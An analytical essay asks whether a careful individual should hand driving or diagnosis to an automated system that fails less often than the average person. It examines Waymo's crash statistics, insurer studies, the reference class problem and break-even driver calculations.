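# Should You Hand Control to an Automated System That Fails Less Often Than the Average Person?

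## The question and the argument for handing over

Automated systems now perform some tasks on which lives depend, such as driving cars and reading medical scans, and at some of these tasks they make fewer errors than people do on average. Whether that gives an individual a reason, or even a duty, to hand the task over is a question in practical ethics and the theory of rational choice. Driverless cars are the best-measured case. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It has since expanded to cities including San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, found that Waymo's cars had fewer crashes per mile overall than human drivers in the same places.

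People usually use such figures to draw a conclusion about a whole country. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, said in an interview on New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that Waymo's data raised the possibility of eliminating car accidents as a leading cause of death in the United States. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes Slotkin's newspaper version of the argument, which compares the case to medical trials that researchers stop early when a treatment works well enough, because it would be unethical to keep giving anyone the placebo. Schneier also includes a reply from an author who thinks a drug company could never excuse deaths in a trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. This reply is a poor account of drug trials, since they exist to compare deaths with and without the treatment. It is stronger as a point about consent, because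 pedestrians never agreed to take part. Both sides are arguing about what a society should allow, which is a different question from how one person should get to work tomorrow.

Take a careful driver who has gone ten years without an injury crash. She drives 12,000 miles a year, so her clean record covers 120,000 miles. She hears that driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than "an average human driver over the same distance", which is how Waymo puts it. She might reason as follows:

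1. The system fails less often than the average person.
2. So I would be safer handing over.
3. So would the people around me.
4. I would lose nothing of comparable weight.
5. So I should hand over.

Readers can easily mistake the first step for the fifth. Some of the words need defining before we ask whether the steps in between are sound.

### What the terms mean

A failure rate is the number of failures of a stated kind divided by exposure, which for cars usually means miles. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles up to June 2026, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82 per cent fewer. Such a comparison must count the same kind of failure for both. According to IIHS, until a rule change in 2025 American regulators made companies log a crash when a driverless car scraped its undercarriage turning into a parking lot. Few human drivers would call the police about that, so counting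 these scrapes only for driverless cars would make the comparison worthless.

The benchmark is the human failure rate to which we compare the system's. To calculate it, Waymo divides the number of police-reported passenger-vehicle crashes in its cities, on the kinds of road its cars use, by the miles such vehicles drove there. It then corrects for unreported injury crashes and for the parts of town where its own cars do most of their driving. The total includes crashes by drunk, sleepy and distracted drivers, so the "average human driver" represents a large pool of people, some of whom drive far less safely than a careful driver.

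Ceding control means letting a system make and carry out a decision without needing your approval at the time. A driver keeps control when a navigation app proposes a route, because she can ignore it. A passenger in a driverless taxi cedes control when the taxi chooses which gap in the traffic to take, even though she chose to travel and where to go. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses "delegation" more broadly, to mean a handover of tasks that also transfers responsibility and accountability. Ceding control transfers only the authority to decide. It doesn't settle who is responsible for a crash, which a passenger might reasonably want settled before she gets in.

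Many cars on sale automate some of the driving without taking control in this sense. The usual scale, from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, the person counts as driving and must supervise, even with her feet off the pedals, according to the chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A Level 3 system drives by itself in certain conditions but needs a person ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system, such as Waymo's, needs no supervision in the conditions it is designed for, and a Level 5 system, which does not yet exist, would need none anywhere.

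The difference matters because a supervised system has no failure rate of its own on the road. Whether a Level 2 car crashes depends on both the machine and the person watching it. If the careful driver buys a car with Level 2 features on the strength of Waymo's record, she is relying on evidence about a different kind of system. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, set supervised systems aside because, they argue, ordinary people will stop paying attention. They instead discuss Level 4 cars that can handle cities and sealed country roads. Bhargava and Berkey (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, write only about Level 5 cars, which nobody can ride in yet.

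The remaining term is agency, which means acting on one's own judgement, so that what happens is one's own doing. Whether a driver brakes in time for a child or too late, the outcome is the driver's doing, but it would not be the doing of a passenger in a driverless taxi. This is one reason people might feel differently about the two cases even when the risks are equal. Choosing the taxi is also an exercise of agency, but the passenger then has no part in the hundreds of small decisions that make up the journey.

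### Facts and values in the five steps

Steps 1, 2 and 3 are factual claims. Step 4 mixes fact with value, and step 5 is a claim about what someone ought to do.

Counting can in principle settle step 1, but step 2 doesn't follow from it. In *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, Bonnefon imagines a rational buyer who learns that a car is 10 per cent safer than the average driver, meaning that it has nine accidents where average drivers have ten. The car would make a buyer of average or below-average skill safer, but someone who would have had six accidents over the same distance would have nine after handing over. Step 2 can also be true when step 1 is false, because a person who has been drinking might be safer in a car that does worse than the average driver. Step 1 is still evidence for step 2, but how strong it is depends on what else the driver knows about herself.

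Step 3 needs separate evidence, because the way a car drives affects who gets hurt as well as how often. Bonnefon gives the example of a car overtaking a cyclist while another car prepares to pass. Leaving the cyclist less room makes the first car's occupants and the other car safer but puts the cyclist at more risk. A system could therefore make its passenger much safer while leaving cyclists no safer, or even in more danger, and a single rate for all crashes would hide this.

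Step 4 requires more than crash data. Part of the task is still factual, because someone has to list what people give up by handing over control, such as the fare, time spent waiting for the car, and practice at driving. Bhargava and Berkey define cost broadly, as anything that sets back a person's interests, including inconvenience. A defender of step 4 then has to weigh these losses, and the loss of agency is the hardest to weigh. An essay on *a duty to use autonomous vehicles* objects that letting machines decide for people makes them less able to choose for themselves and so infantilizes them. This seems overblown as a description of a taxi ride, since riding a bus doesn't infantilize passengers. But there may still be a loss of agency that crash statistics don't record, and if there is, a defender of step 4 has to argue that it is small.

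How small it has to be depends on the size of the gain. Suppose someone's injury crash rate equals Waymo's human benchmark and she drives 12,000 miles a year on similar city streets. Handing over would spare her about 0.037 injury crashes a year, or one in 27 years, counting every crash in which anybody reports an injury, however slight. Compared with that, a few minutes' extra waiting seems a weak reason to keep driving. It is less clear that the gain would outweigh everything a person might care about, and a careful driver may well gain less, since her crash rate may be below the benchmark.

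Even if steps 1 to 4 are all true, they don't establish step 5 on their own. The "should" in step 5 depends on an unstated principle, roughly that a person ought to take the safer of two options when she doesn't have to give up anything of comparable importance to do so. Most people accept something like this when the risk falls on others, but many reject it when the risk falls only on themselves, for example when they go climbing.

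### What "should" might mean

Four different conclusions can pass under the words "I should hand over", and they need different support.

The first claim is that handing over is prudent, meaning that it serves the driver's own interests. This depends on step 2 and on what she personally would lose, not on the safety of other people. A much weaker claim is that handing over is permissible, meaning that she wrongs nobody by doing it. This can be true even when handing over is imprudent. For example, an excellent driver might accept slightly more risk to herself so that she can sleep in a driverless taxi. That seems to be her own business, as long as the taxi is no more dangerous to pedestrians than her own driving.

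If she has a duty to hand over, she would do wrong by driving. The argument for this duty depends mostly on step 3. Sparrow and Howard hold that people arguably have a right to risk their own lives, but a much weaker right to impose risks on others who have not consented. Bhargava and Berkey also base their argument on the risk to others, and say their principle would not oblige anyone to give up motorcycles just because riding one endangers the rider. On these views, a person driving alone on an empty private road could therefore have an excellent prudential reason to hand over but no duty to do so.

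The claim that the law may require handing over goes further still. Many wrongs are legal, and a law would also bind drivers who would lose more than they gain by handing over. Bhargava and Berkey argue that under certain conditions driving would become morally impermissible, and then argue separately, drawing on the case for compulsory vaccination, that the state could ban the production and sale of new conventional cars. Sparrow and Howard reach the legal claim more quickly. In some places they write that driving *should* be illegal once machines are safer for third parties, and in others that it *will* be, which predicts legislation without giving a reason for it.

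Population averages matter more to some of the four than to others. A legislature has to choose one rule for millions of drivers it can't easily tell apart, so it has good reason to go by the average. This is why Slotkin's argument is strongest when he presents it as one about public health. The careful driver is choosing for herself, and she can use the average only if she also has some belief about how she compares with it.

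### The same argument in medicine

A patient choosing between a doctor and a diagnostic system can reason in the same five steps. The system misses fewer cancers than the average doctor, so she would be safer relying on it; so would other patients in her position; she would lose nothing of comparable weight; so she should rely on it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, discusses a similar "track-record" argument, which holds that a person does best to replace her own reasons with the verdict of an authority that reliably outperforms her, since mixing the two risks making her less accurate. That argument compares the authority with the person herself, but the patient knows only how the system compares with an average doctor. Her own doctor may be better or worse than average, so step 2 again does not follow from step 1. Lange rejects replacing one's own reasons entirely and recommends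 strong deference by default, which the user should withhold when, for example, the question lies outside the system's validated domain. Step 4 is slightly different for the patient, because she was never going to make the diagnosis herself and the system would mostly displace her doctor's judgement.

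## What the safety record of driverless cars shows

Step 1 of the argument is that the system fails less often than the average person. To test this for driverless cars, as Waymo points out, a researcher needs only four counts: crashes and miles for the driverless cars, and crashes and miles for human drivers. But companies and human drivers report crashes differently, and their cars drive on different streets, so the researcher has to choose which crashes and which drivers to include. These choices change the numbers a good deal, though so far they have not changed which group has the lower crash rate.

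### How Waymo makes the comparison

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million around San Francisco, 67 million in Los Angeles, and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts crashes in which anyone reports an injury, those in which an airbag goes off, and those in which someone is seriously injured or killed. It includes injuries to people outside its cars and crashes that were somebody else's fault.

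Crash rates here are measured in crashed vehicles per million miles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but there are two crashed vehicles. When a driverless taxi hits another car, that car usually belongs to someone outside the fleet, so the fleet's figures include only the taxi and its miles. Comparing this rate with human crashes per mile would make people look almost twice as safe as they are, because the average crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles. The rate of crashed vehicles is also the relevant one for an individual, since it measures the chance that her own car will be in a crash.

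The human benchmark excludes freeway crashes and miles because Waymo's cars have done little freeway driving. Waymo also reweights the benchmark by area to match where its taxis drive. If people in a city have six injury crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre, the city's average is three. A taxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of five, the rate human drivers would have on the same mix of streets. Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, since the mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if its taxis work more at night than ordinary drivers do, the benchmark is slightly too low.

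The last adjustment is for crashes that nobody reports to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates that these make up 32 per cent of injury crashes, so the adjustment multiplies the recorded human injury rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. It relies on a national estimate that may not fit these particular cities. Without it, the benchmark falls from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74 per cent lower, compared with 82 per cent with the adjustment.

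At the benchmark rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the distance they drove. They had about 180. They had three crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with about 58 at the benchmark rate. That is a reduction of 95 per cent, with no correction for unreported crashes. These results have been fairly stable. In March, after just over 170 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported 92 per cent fewer serious crashes and the same 82 per cent reduction in crashes causing any injury.

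The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco, mostly because the benchmark rates for human drivers differ. Those benchmarks are 2.49 in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's own rates are 0.86 and 0.67. The size of the gain in San Francisco therefore depends heavily on an estimate of how often people crash there, which Waymo put at 7.91 in an earlier edition of its figures.

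### What the insurers' researchers found

Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by adding them to the human count. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) instead leaves out of the driverless count any crashes that a human driver would never have reported. The study comes from IIHS, which American car insurers fund.

The researchers found 977 separate incidents between July 2021 and December 2024 in the reports that every driverless car company must file with NHTSA. They discarded about a quarter, mostly because the incident happened off the public road, a person was driving, or there was no real crash. They then read the written accounts of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and well-known brand. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, and 64 of these involved a Waymo with no human driver.

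This method depends on judgement, but the researchers could check it against signs of police involvement in the reports. They found such signs in 68 per cent of the "yes" cases, 42 per cent of the "maybe" cases and 16 per cent of the "no" cases, and take this as evidence that they erred towards counting too many incidents. That may be a little optimistic, because the percentages imply police involvement in roughly 180 incidents, more than the 159 they counted. Even so, raising Waymo's crash rate in proportion would only cut their headline reduction from 68 to about 64 per cent.

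Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is 60 to 75 per cent. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81 per cent.

| | Waymo, to June 2026 | Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 50 million |
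| Human drivers in the comparison | Those in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives | Those in the whole urban area |
| Allowance for unreported crashes | Raises the human injury rate | Drops driverless crashes that people would not report |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 3.77 | About 1.5 |
| Reduction in injury crashes | 82% | 81% |

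The two reductions are nearly identical, but the crash rates used to calculate them are very different. The earlier estimate that handing over control would spare an average driver one injury crash in 27 years used Waymo's benchmark. The insurers' numbers, which include only crashes that someone would report to the police, give one in about 70 years. The careful driver can be fairly confident that the system does better than the average driver, but she should be much less confident about how much this would benefit her.

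Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars had 76 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin they had 3 or 4 per cent more, depending on the rounding. The Austin result is based on only 555,000 driverless miles and two crashes, compared with the 1.9 that human drivers would have had. If Waymo had had one crash there, the result would have been 48 per cent fewer. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes.

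In San Francisco, the gap between 35 per cent and Waymo's 90 per cent arises partly because the lower figure includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, the insurers' rates give a reduction of 76 per cent. The rest of the gap comes from the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo was driving mostly within San Francisco. Their human injury rate is 1.27, against Waymo's benchmark of 6.71. Removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes lowers 6.71 to about 4.6, so the choice of streets presumably explains most of the remaining difference. The insurers' approach is simpler and easier for others to repeat, but Waymo's choice seems closer to the right one for someone who would otherwise drive through central San Francisco, because it reflects the streets she would use.

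### Self-reported data and empty cars

Waymo assesses its own safety record, so its results may be biased. Waymo points out that the law requires it to report these crashes to the government, and that it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. Its researchers have also had the method peer reviewed. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 56.7 million miles. It found significantly lower rates of injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries than the human benchmarks, and no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse.

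The insurers' study is stronger support, but it isn't fully independent, because the mileage figures still come from Waymo. This is unlikely to overturn the result, since Waymo would have to be overstating its miles more than fivefold to hide an injury rate as high as the human benchmark.

The companies also write the accounts of their own crashes, which could bias readers more subtly. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify the same federal reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model, given the company's account, classified only seven that way. People may read these accounts more sceptically, but Teoh and colleagues were reading the same kind of text.

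A better objection is that many of the cars are empty when they crash. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a letter that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in February 2026. According to the letter, 45 per cent of the crashes that Waymo reports involve no passengers. The group's president, Cathy Chase, argues that an empty car lowers the injury rate "by default", because there is nobody in it to hurt, and that it makes little sense to claim this as a safety benefit when the cars are meant to carry people.

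Chase is right that empty cars make Waymo look safer. In the insurers' sample, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty, and 81 per cent of the crashes with an empty Waymo caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent of those with someone aboard. Jang looked at the more serious driverless crashes from all companies and found that 28 per cent injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of human crashes. When the driverless car was occupied, 44 per cent did, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap in injury rates.

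But that gap concerns how bad crashes are, and Waymo also has fewer of them. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved and that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82 per cent. We can also roughly limit how much empty cars bias the injury rate. Nobody outside the company knows what share of its miles the cars drive empty, but assume it is half, in line with the share of crashes. If we also assume, unrealistically, that empty cars never injure anyone, then all the injury crashes belong to the occupied half of the miles, and the rate there is 1.34 per million miles, still 64 per cent below the benchmark.

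According to the same letter, about 80 per cent of Waymo's crashes are rear-end impacts, compared with about 30 per cent for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found a much smaller difference, with front-to-rear collisions making up 30 per cent of Waymo's police-reportable crashes and 31 per cent of human drivers'. The findings may differ because the letter's count is not limited to crashes that a person would report. In two-vehicle front-to-rear collisions involving a Waymo, the Waymo was nearly always the car in front.

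### Why deaths are harder to compare

Shaun Kildare, the campaign group's research director, told Hawkins that Waymo's mileage is "a drop in the bucket" because Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. This is mistaken as an objection to the injury figures, because the reliability of a comparison depends on the number of events in the smaller group, and hardly on that group's share of all driving. The benchmark predicted 1,020 injury crashes and 180 happened, a gap too large to put down to luck. Kildare does have a point about deaths, because they are rare per mile for human drivers too, which leaves few to compare.

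In the areas the insurers studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one every 45 million miles. Over a distance in which a fleet exactly as deadly as those drivers would have *m* fatal crashes on average, its chance of having none is e^(−*m*), assuming that such crashes happen independently. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *m* is about 3. So a fleet would have to drive roughly 136 million miles without a fatal crash before we could say with 95 per cent confidence that it was less deadly than human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this kind of calculation well known in 2016.

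Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that the insurers studied. This is very weak evidence that its cars are less deadly than human drivers, since a fleet equally deadly would have had about a one in three chance of the same result.

According to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless car happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, while an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) says that a human driver hit the queue of cars at 98 miles per hour and killed someone in another car, which then bumped the Waymo. The Waymo was not at fault, but the crash still belongs in Waymo's count of fatal crashes, because the count for human drivers also includes blameless drivers.

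With one fatal crash, the distance required for a statistically significant result rises from 136 million miles to about 215 million, and with two to about 286 million. Waymo has driven 271 million miles, so at this human rate its result would be significant with one fatal crash but not with two. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it hasn't driven enough miles.

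Even a statistically significant result would show only that the rate was lower, not by how much. Suppose a system is 20 per cent less deadly than human drivers. Over three billion miles, we would expect about 66 fatal crashes at the human rate and 53 from the system, which is roughly the smallest gap we could distinguish from luck. Waymo would need about eleven times its present mileage to have even a 50 per cent chance of detecting this difference.

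The same problem can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, a 2026 report by a street-safety group and researchers at Hunter College, compares Waymo with New York's taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers, whom robotaxis would most likely replace. It concludes that Waymo has fewer injury crashes but, as Gothamist reported, 1.5 times their rate of serious or fatal ones. Miller replies that the January 2025 crash makes up a third of the statistical case. Without it, the two rates would be about equal. It would be unfair to drop Waymo's blameless crashes and keep those of the taxi drivers, but a result that depends on one crash is weak evidence. Open Plans itself says that Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to settle the matter. The New York figures also look odd, since they imply that the city's for-hire vehicles are 14 times less likely than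 its average vehicle to be in a serious or fatal crash, and the researchers acknowledge discrepancies in the city's data.

There is indirect evidence that driverless cars will prove less deadly. The serious crashes that fell by 95 per cent include fatal ones, and it would be surprising if serious injuries fell that far and deaths didn't fall at all. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in their place. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. However, the simulation is the company's own and, more fundamentally, replaying human crashes can't reveal fatal mistakes that only the system would make.

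### Roads, companies and harms outside the record

All of this evidence comes from ordinary streets in a few warm American cities, with no significant snow. Both studies leave out freeways, which account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the insurers' data. The evidence also comes disproportionately from slow streets. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes, although the police records often omit the speed limit. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to cities that Waymo has yet to enter.

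The warning about other companies matters because they do not publish the miles they drive. The insurers counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, which stopped its driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and ten for Zoox. Without mileage, nobody outside these companies can turn such counts into rates. Jang instead compares the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, and finds that collisions during turns across traffic and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of the crashes involving driverless cars. That comparison covers every company, but a company with a reassuring mix of crashes could still crash far too often.

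Tesla advertises safety figures for its Full Self-Driving software, but a person has to supervise the version it sells to drivers, so those figures measure a person and a machine together. Citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey wrote in a letter to NHTSA that Tesla appeared to have used "misleading and incomplete safety statistics" to promote the software (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Waymo's record can't show how safe Tesla's software would be without supervision. It also doesn't describe a car working entirely alone, since a Waymo can request advice from a human agent in confusing situations.

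The crash counts omit some harms. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car allegedly helped to cause them, because police records also omit vehicles that weren't hit. That makes the comparison fair, but it means that a taxi could stop awkwardly and cause two other cars to collide without the crash being counted. The counts also leave out blocked roads. Hawkins reports that a Waymo held up an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and Smart Cities Dive describes Waymos stopping and blocking traffic in San Francisco when a power cut knocked out the traffic lights. Human drivers also get in the way of ambulances, and nobody seems to have counted how often they or Waymos do so per mile.

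## From the population's average to one person's risk

Step 2 of the argument, that the careful driver would be safer handing over control, depends on her own crash rate, which nobody publishes. Waymo says its comparison measures how its cars affect the "status quo" of driving in its cities, so to use it she has to estimate how she differs from the current drivers there.

### Which average applies to her

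Suppose she is 45, lives in Los Angeles and never drives after drinking. She could estimate her crash rate from the rate of a group she belongs to, but she belongs to many groups with different rates. Waymo's benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles across all five of its cities, but 2.49 in Los Angeles and 1.95 in Phoenix. She is also a sober driver, a middle-aged driver and someone who is usually home before the riskier late-night hours. Waymo's published benchmark doesn't separate those hours, although according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026), the company now seems to have found traffic and crash data that would let it do so.

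Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of it arise for all the main accounts of probability, not only the one that defines probability as frequency within a group. On his view, the basic notion is the probability of one thing given another. The probability that she crashes given that she drives in Los Angeles is different from the probability given that she is also sober, and neither is *the* probability that she crashes.

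She can still decide, because she only needs the best estimate she can make from what she knows about herself. The usual advice, which goes back to Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest group with reliable statistics. For drivers that group is quite wide because, as Waymo points out, mileage data are rarely detailed enough to separate one kind of driver from another. The police can record that a driver was drunk when he crashed, but nobody records how many miles people drive drunk without crashing.

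People also move in and out of some groups. Even a careful person is one of the "attentive drivers" only some of the time, and Waymo gives this as a reason why it can't work out a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. If the careful driver compares the taxi with herself at her most alert, she leaves out the evenings when she is tired and thinking about work, which also count towards her crash rate.

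### Why most drivers can be better than average

If a hundred drivers each drive a million miles, and ninety of them have 2 injury crashes each while the other ten have 20 each, they have 380 crashes in total. The mean is 3.8, which is close to Waymo's benchmark, so ninety per cent of these drivers are better than average. At most half of a group can be better than its median, which here is 2, but a few terrible drivers can raise the mean well above what is typical.

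If all hundred switch to a system that has 3 injury crashes per million miles, the total falls from 380 to 300, so step 1 is true and a legislator might reasonably be pleased. But ninety of the hundred now crash 50 per cent more often. The ten worst drivers avoid 170 crashes between them, while the other ninety have 90 more in total. If only the ten worst switched, the total would fall further, to 210. With a system at Waymo's rate of 0.67, there is no such conflict, because even the ninety good drivers would have only a third as many crashes.

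Waymo's large advantage over the mean doesn't guarantee this result, however. If the ninety had 0.5 crashes each and the ten had 33.5, the mean would still be 3.8 and the system would still beat it by 82 per cent, but ninety per cent of drivers would be safer driving themselves. This distribution is hard to believe, though, because one driver in ten would have an injury crash every two and a half years at 12,000 miles a year.

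Real drivers probably differ in roughly this lopsided way, though less dramatically. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Eric Teoh, who led the insurers' study, agrees that Waymo's cars may do better because they never get drunk or distracted and, as far as his team knows, don't speed. The careful driver mostly avoids these failings too, so she already has part of Waymo's advantage.

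It is hard to say how much of the average risk comes from a small group of dangerous drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that during the pandemic Americans drove about 13 per cent fewer miles, but road deaths rose by 6 per cent. It attributes the rise to a small number of people who sped, drove impaired or didn't wear seat belts. Cars and roads can't have changed much in that time, so behaviour probably explains most of the rise. But emptier roads may also have tempted ordinary drivers to speed, in which case the dangerous group was larger than the paper suggests.

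Drunk driving is involved in about three in ten American road deaths, by NHTSA's counts. If some kind of bad driving accounts for a share *c* of crashes and a share *m* of miles, everyone else's crash rate is the average multiplied by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *m*). Suppose drunk drivers had 30 per cent of injury crashes and drove almost none of the miles. Everyone else's rate would then be 70 per cent of the average, or about 2.6 per million miles, which is much better than the average of 3.77 but still four times Waymo's rate. Distraction and inexperience would lower the figure further for an attentive adult, but for her rate to fall to Waymo's 0.67, the failings she avoids would have to account for 82 per cent of all injury crashes.

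### The break-even driver

A driver breaks even on safety by handing over if her failure rate equals the system's. On Waymo's figures, the average driver has 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and the system has 0.67, so the break-even driver is about 5.6 times safer than average. The insurers' injury-crash rates give a similar figure, 5.3. At Waymo's rate, she would have one injury crash every 1.5 million miles, or every 124 years at 12,000 miles a year. Understanding AI treats 50 million miles as roughly 70 lifetimes of driving, so she would expect one injury crash in about two lifetimes.

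The multiple depends on the city:

| City | Human drivers, injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | How many times safer than average the break-even driver is |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 10 |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | 6.2 |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 3.5 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 2.9 |

To do better than the taxi in any of these cities, a driver would need a rate below 0.9 crashes per million miles. In Los Angeles she need only be three times safer than her neighbours to reach that rate, but this doesn't make it easier to reach. Her neighbours crash less per mile than San Francisco's drivers do, at least on the streets that Waymo uses, so it is harder to be safer than them by a large factor.

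Could anyone drive that well? A driver who made no mistakes still wouldn't reach zero, because these rates include crashes that other people cause. Understanding AI notes that in most Waymo crashes, the Waymo was following the rules and a human driver was breaking them. A faultless human driver would face the same traffic, so Waymo's breakdown by type of crash allows a rough estimate of how often she would still crash.

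Over the distance Waymo has driven, human drivers at the benchmark rate would have been in about 641 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, side to side or front to rear. If one driver is to blame in each collision, these drivers would be blameless in roughly half, or 320. So a person who never caused a crash, but was only average at avoiding crashes that other people cause, would have about 1.2 injury crashes per million miles from these collisions alone. That is nearly twice Waymo's rate for all injury crashes combined. Without the correction for crashes that nobody reports to the police, the rate would be 0.8, still higher than Waymo's.

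Even a driver who is never at fault breaks even only if she also avoids most of the crashes that other people's mistakes would otherwise cause. Waymo's cars seem to be very good at this. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404. But they are no better than people at avoiding being hit from behind. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, nearly always as the car in front. The benchmark predicts 169, and human drivers are the ones in front in about half of those, or about 85. This suggests that anyone driving on these streets would have at least about 0.3 injury crashes per million miles, unless she is unusually good at avoiding being hit from behind. If so, even a perfect driver could be only about twelve times safer than average, and a break-even driver is already almost halfway to that limit.

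Most careful drivers probably fall well short of break-even, but they may still gain much less than the average driver by handing over control. Someone two and a half times safer than average has about 1.5 injury crashes per million miles. If she drives 12,000 miles a year, handing over would spare her one injury crash a century, about a quarter of the average driver's benefit. Step 2 would be true of her, but she would gain little to weigh against whatever she would lose under step 4.

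### Comparisons with better drivers

For a careful driver, a sober person watching the road is a more relevant comparison than the average driver, and Waymo's researchers have simulated one. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues call this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It estimates how quickly an alert person would react to a developing emergency, and how they would then brake or steer.

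The researchers started from real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which Waymo had earlier simulated its own system. They kept the cases in which the system had to brake or swerve at the last moment in response to someone else's unexpected action, and left out those in which another vehicle hit it from behind. In the remaining 16 cases, Waymo's system prevented 12 crashes and the NIEON driver prevented 10. The system cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 93 per cent and the NIEON driver by 84 per cent, so the alert human left more than twice as much risk as the system did.

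All the authors worked at Waymo, and a difference of two crashes in 16 could easily be luck. The system left less risk of serious injury than the NIEON driver in every case, which is more impressive but still depends on the company's simulator. A larger limitation is that the NIEON driver enters each emergency at the speed and position Waymo's system had chosen, so the test measures only last-moment reactions. A careful driver's main strength may be that she slows down before a blind corner and needs no quick reactions, and the test doesn't measure that. The NIEON driver also benefits from Waymo's own caution before the emergency.

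The comparison favors people in one respect, because NIEON is an always-attentive driver who, the authors write, "does not exist in the human population". It is hard to make real drivers this attentive. Scanlon and colleagues cite research on everyday driving in which people who weren't using their phones were more likely to be doing something else distracting. Avoiding the phone therefore improved safety less than a comparison with a model driver would suggest.

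In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a newer model, ReD, developed with researchers at TU Delft. Unlike NIEON, ReD also simulates how a competent driver anticipates danger and avoids emergencies. It could be a much better test of step 2, but the announcement includes no figures comparing ReD with Waymo's system.

Insurance claims provide another stronger benchmark. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. These were reductions of 88 and 92 per cent compared with all human drivers, and of 86 and 90 per cent compared with a separate group driving the latest generation of cars.

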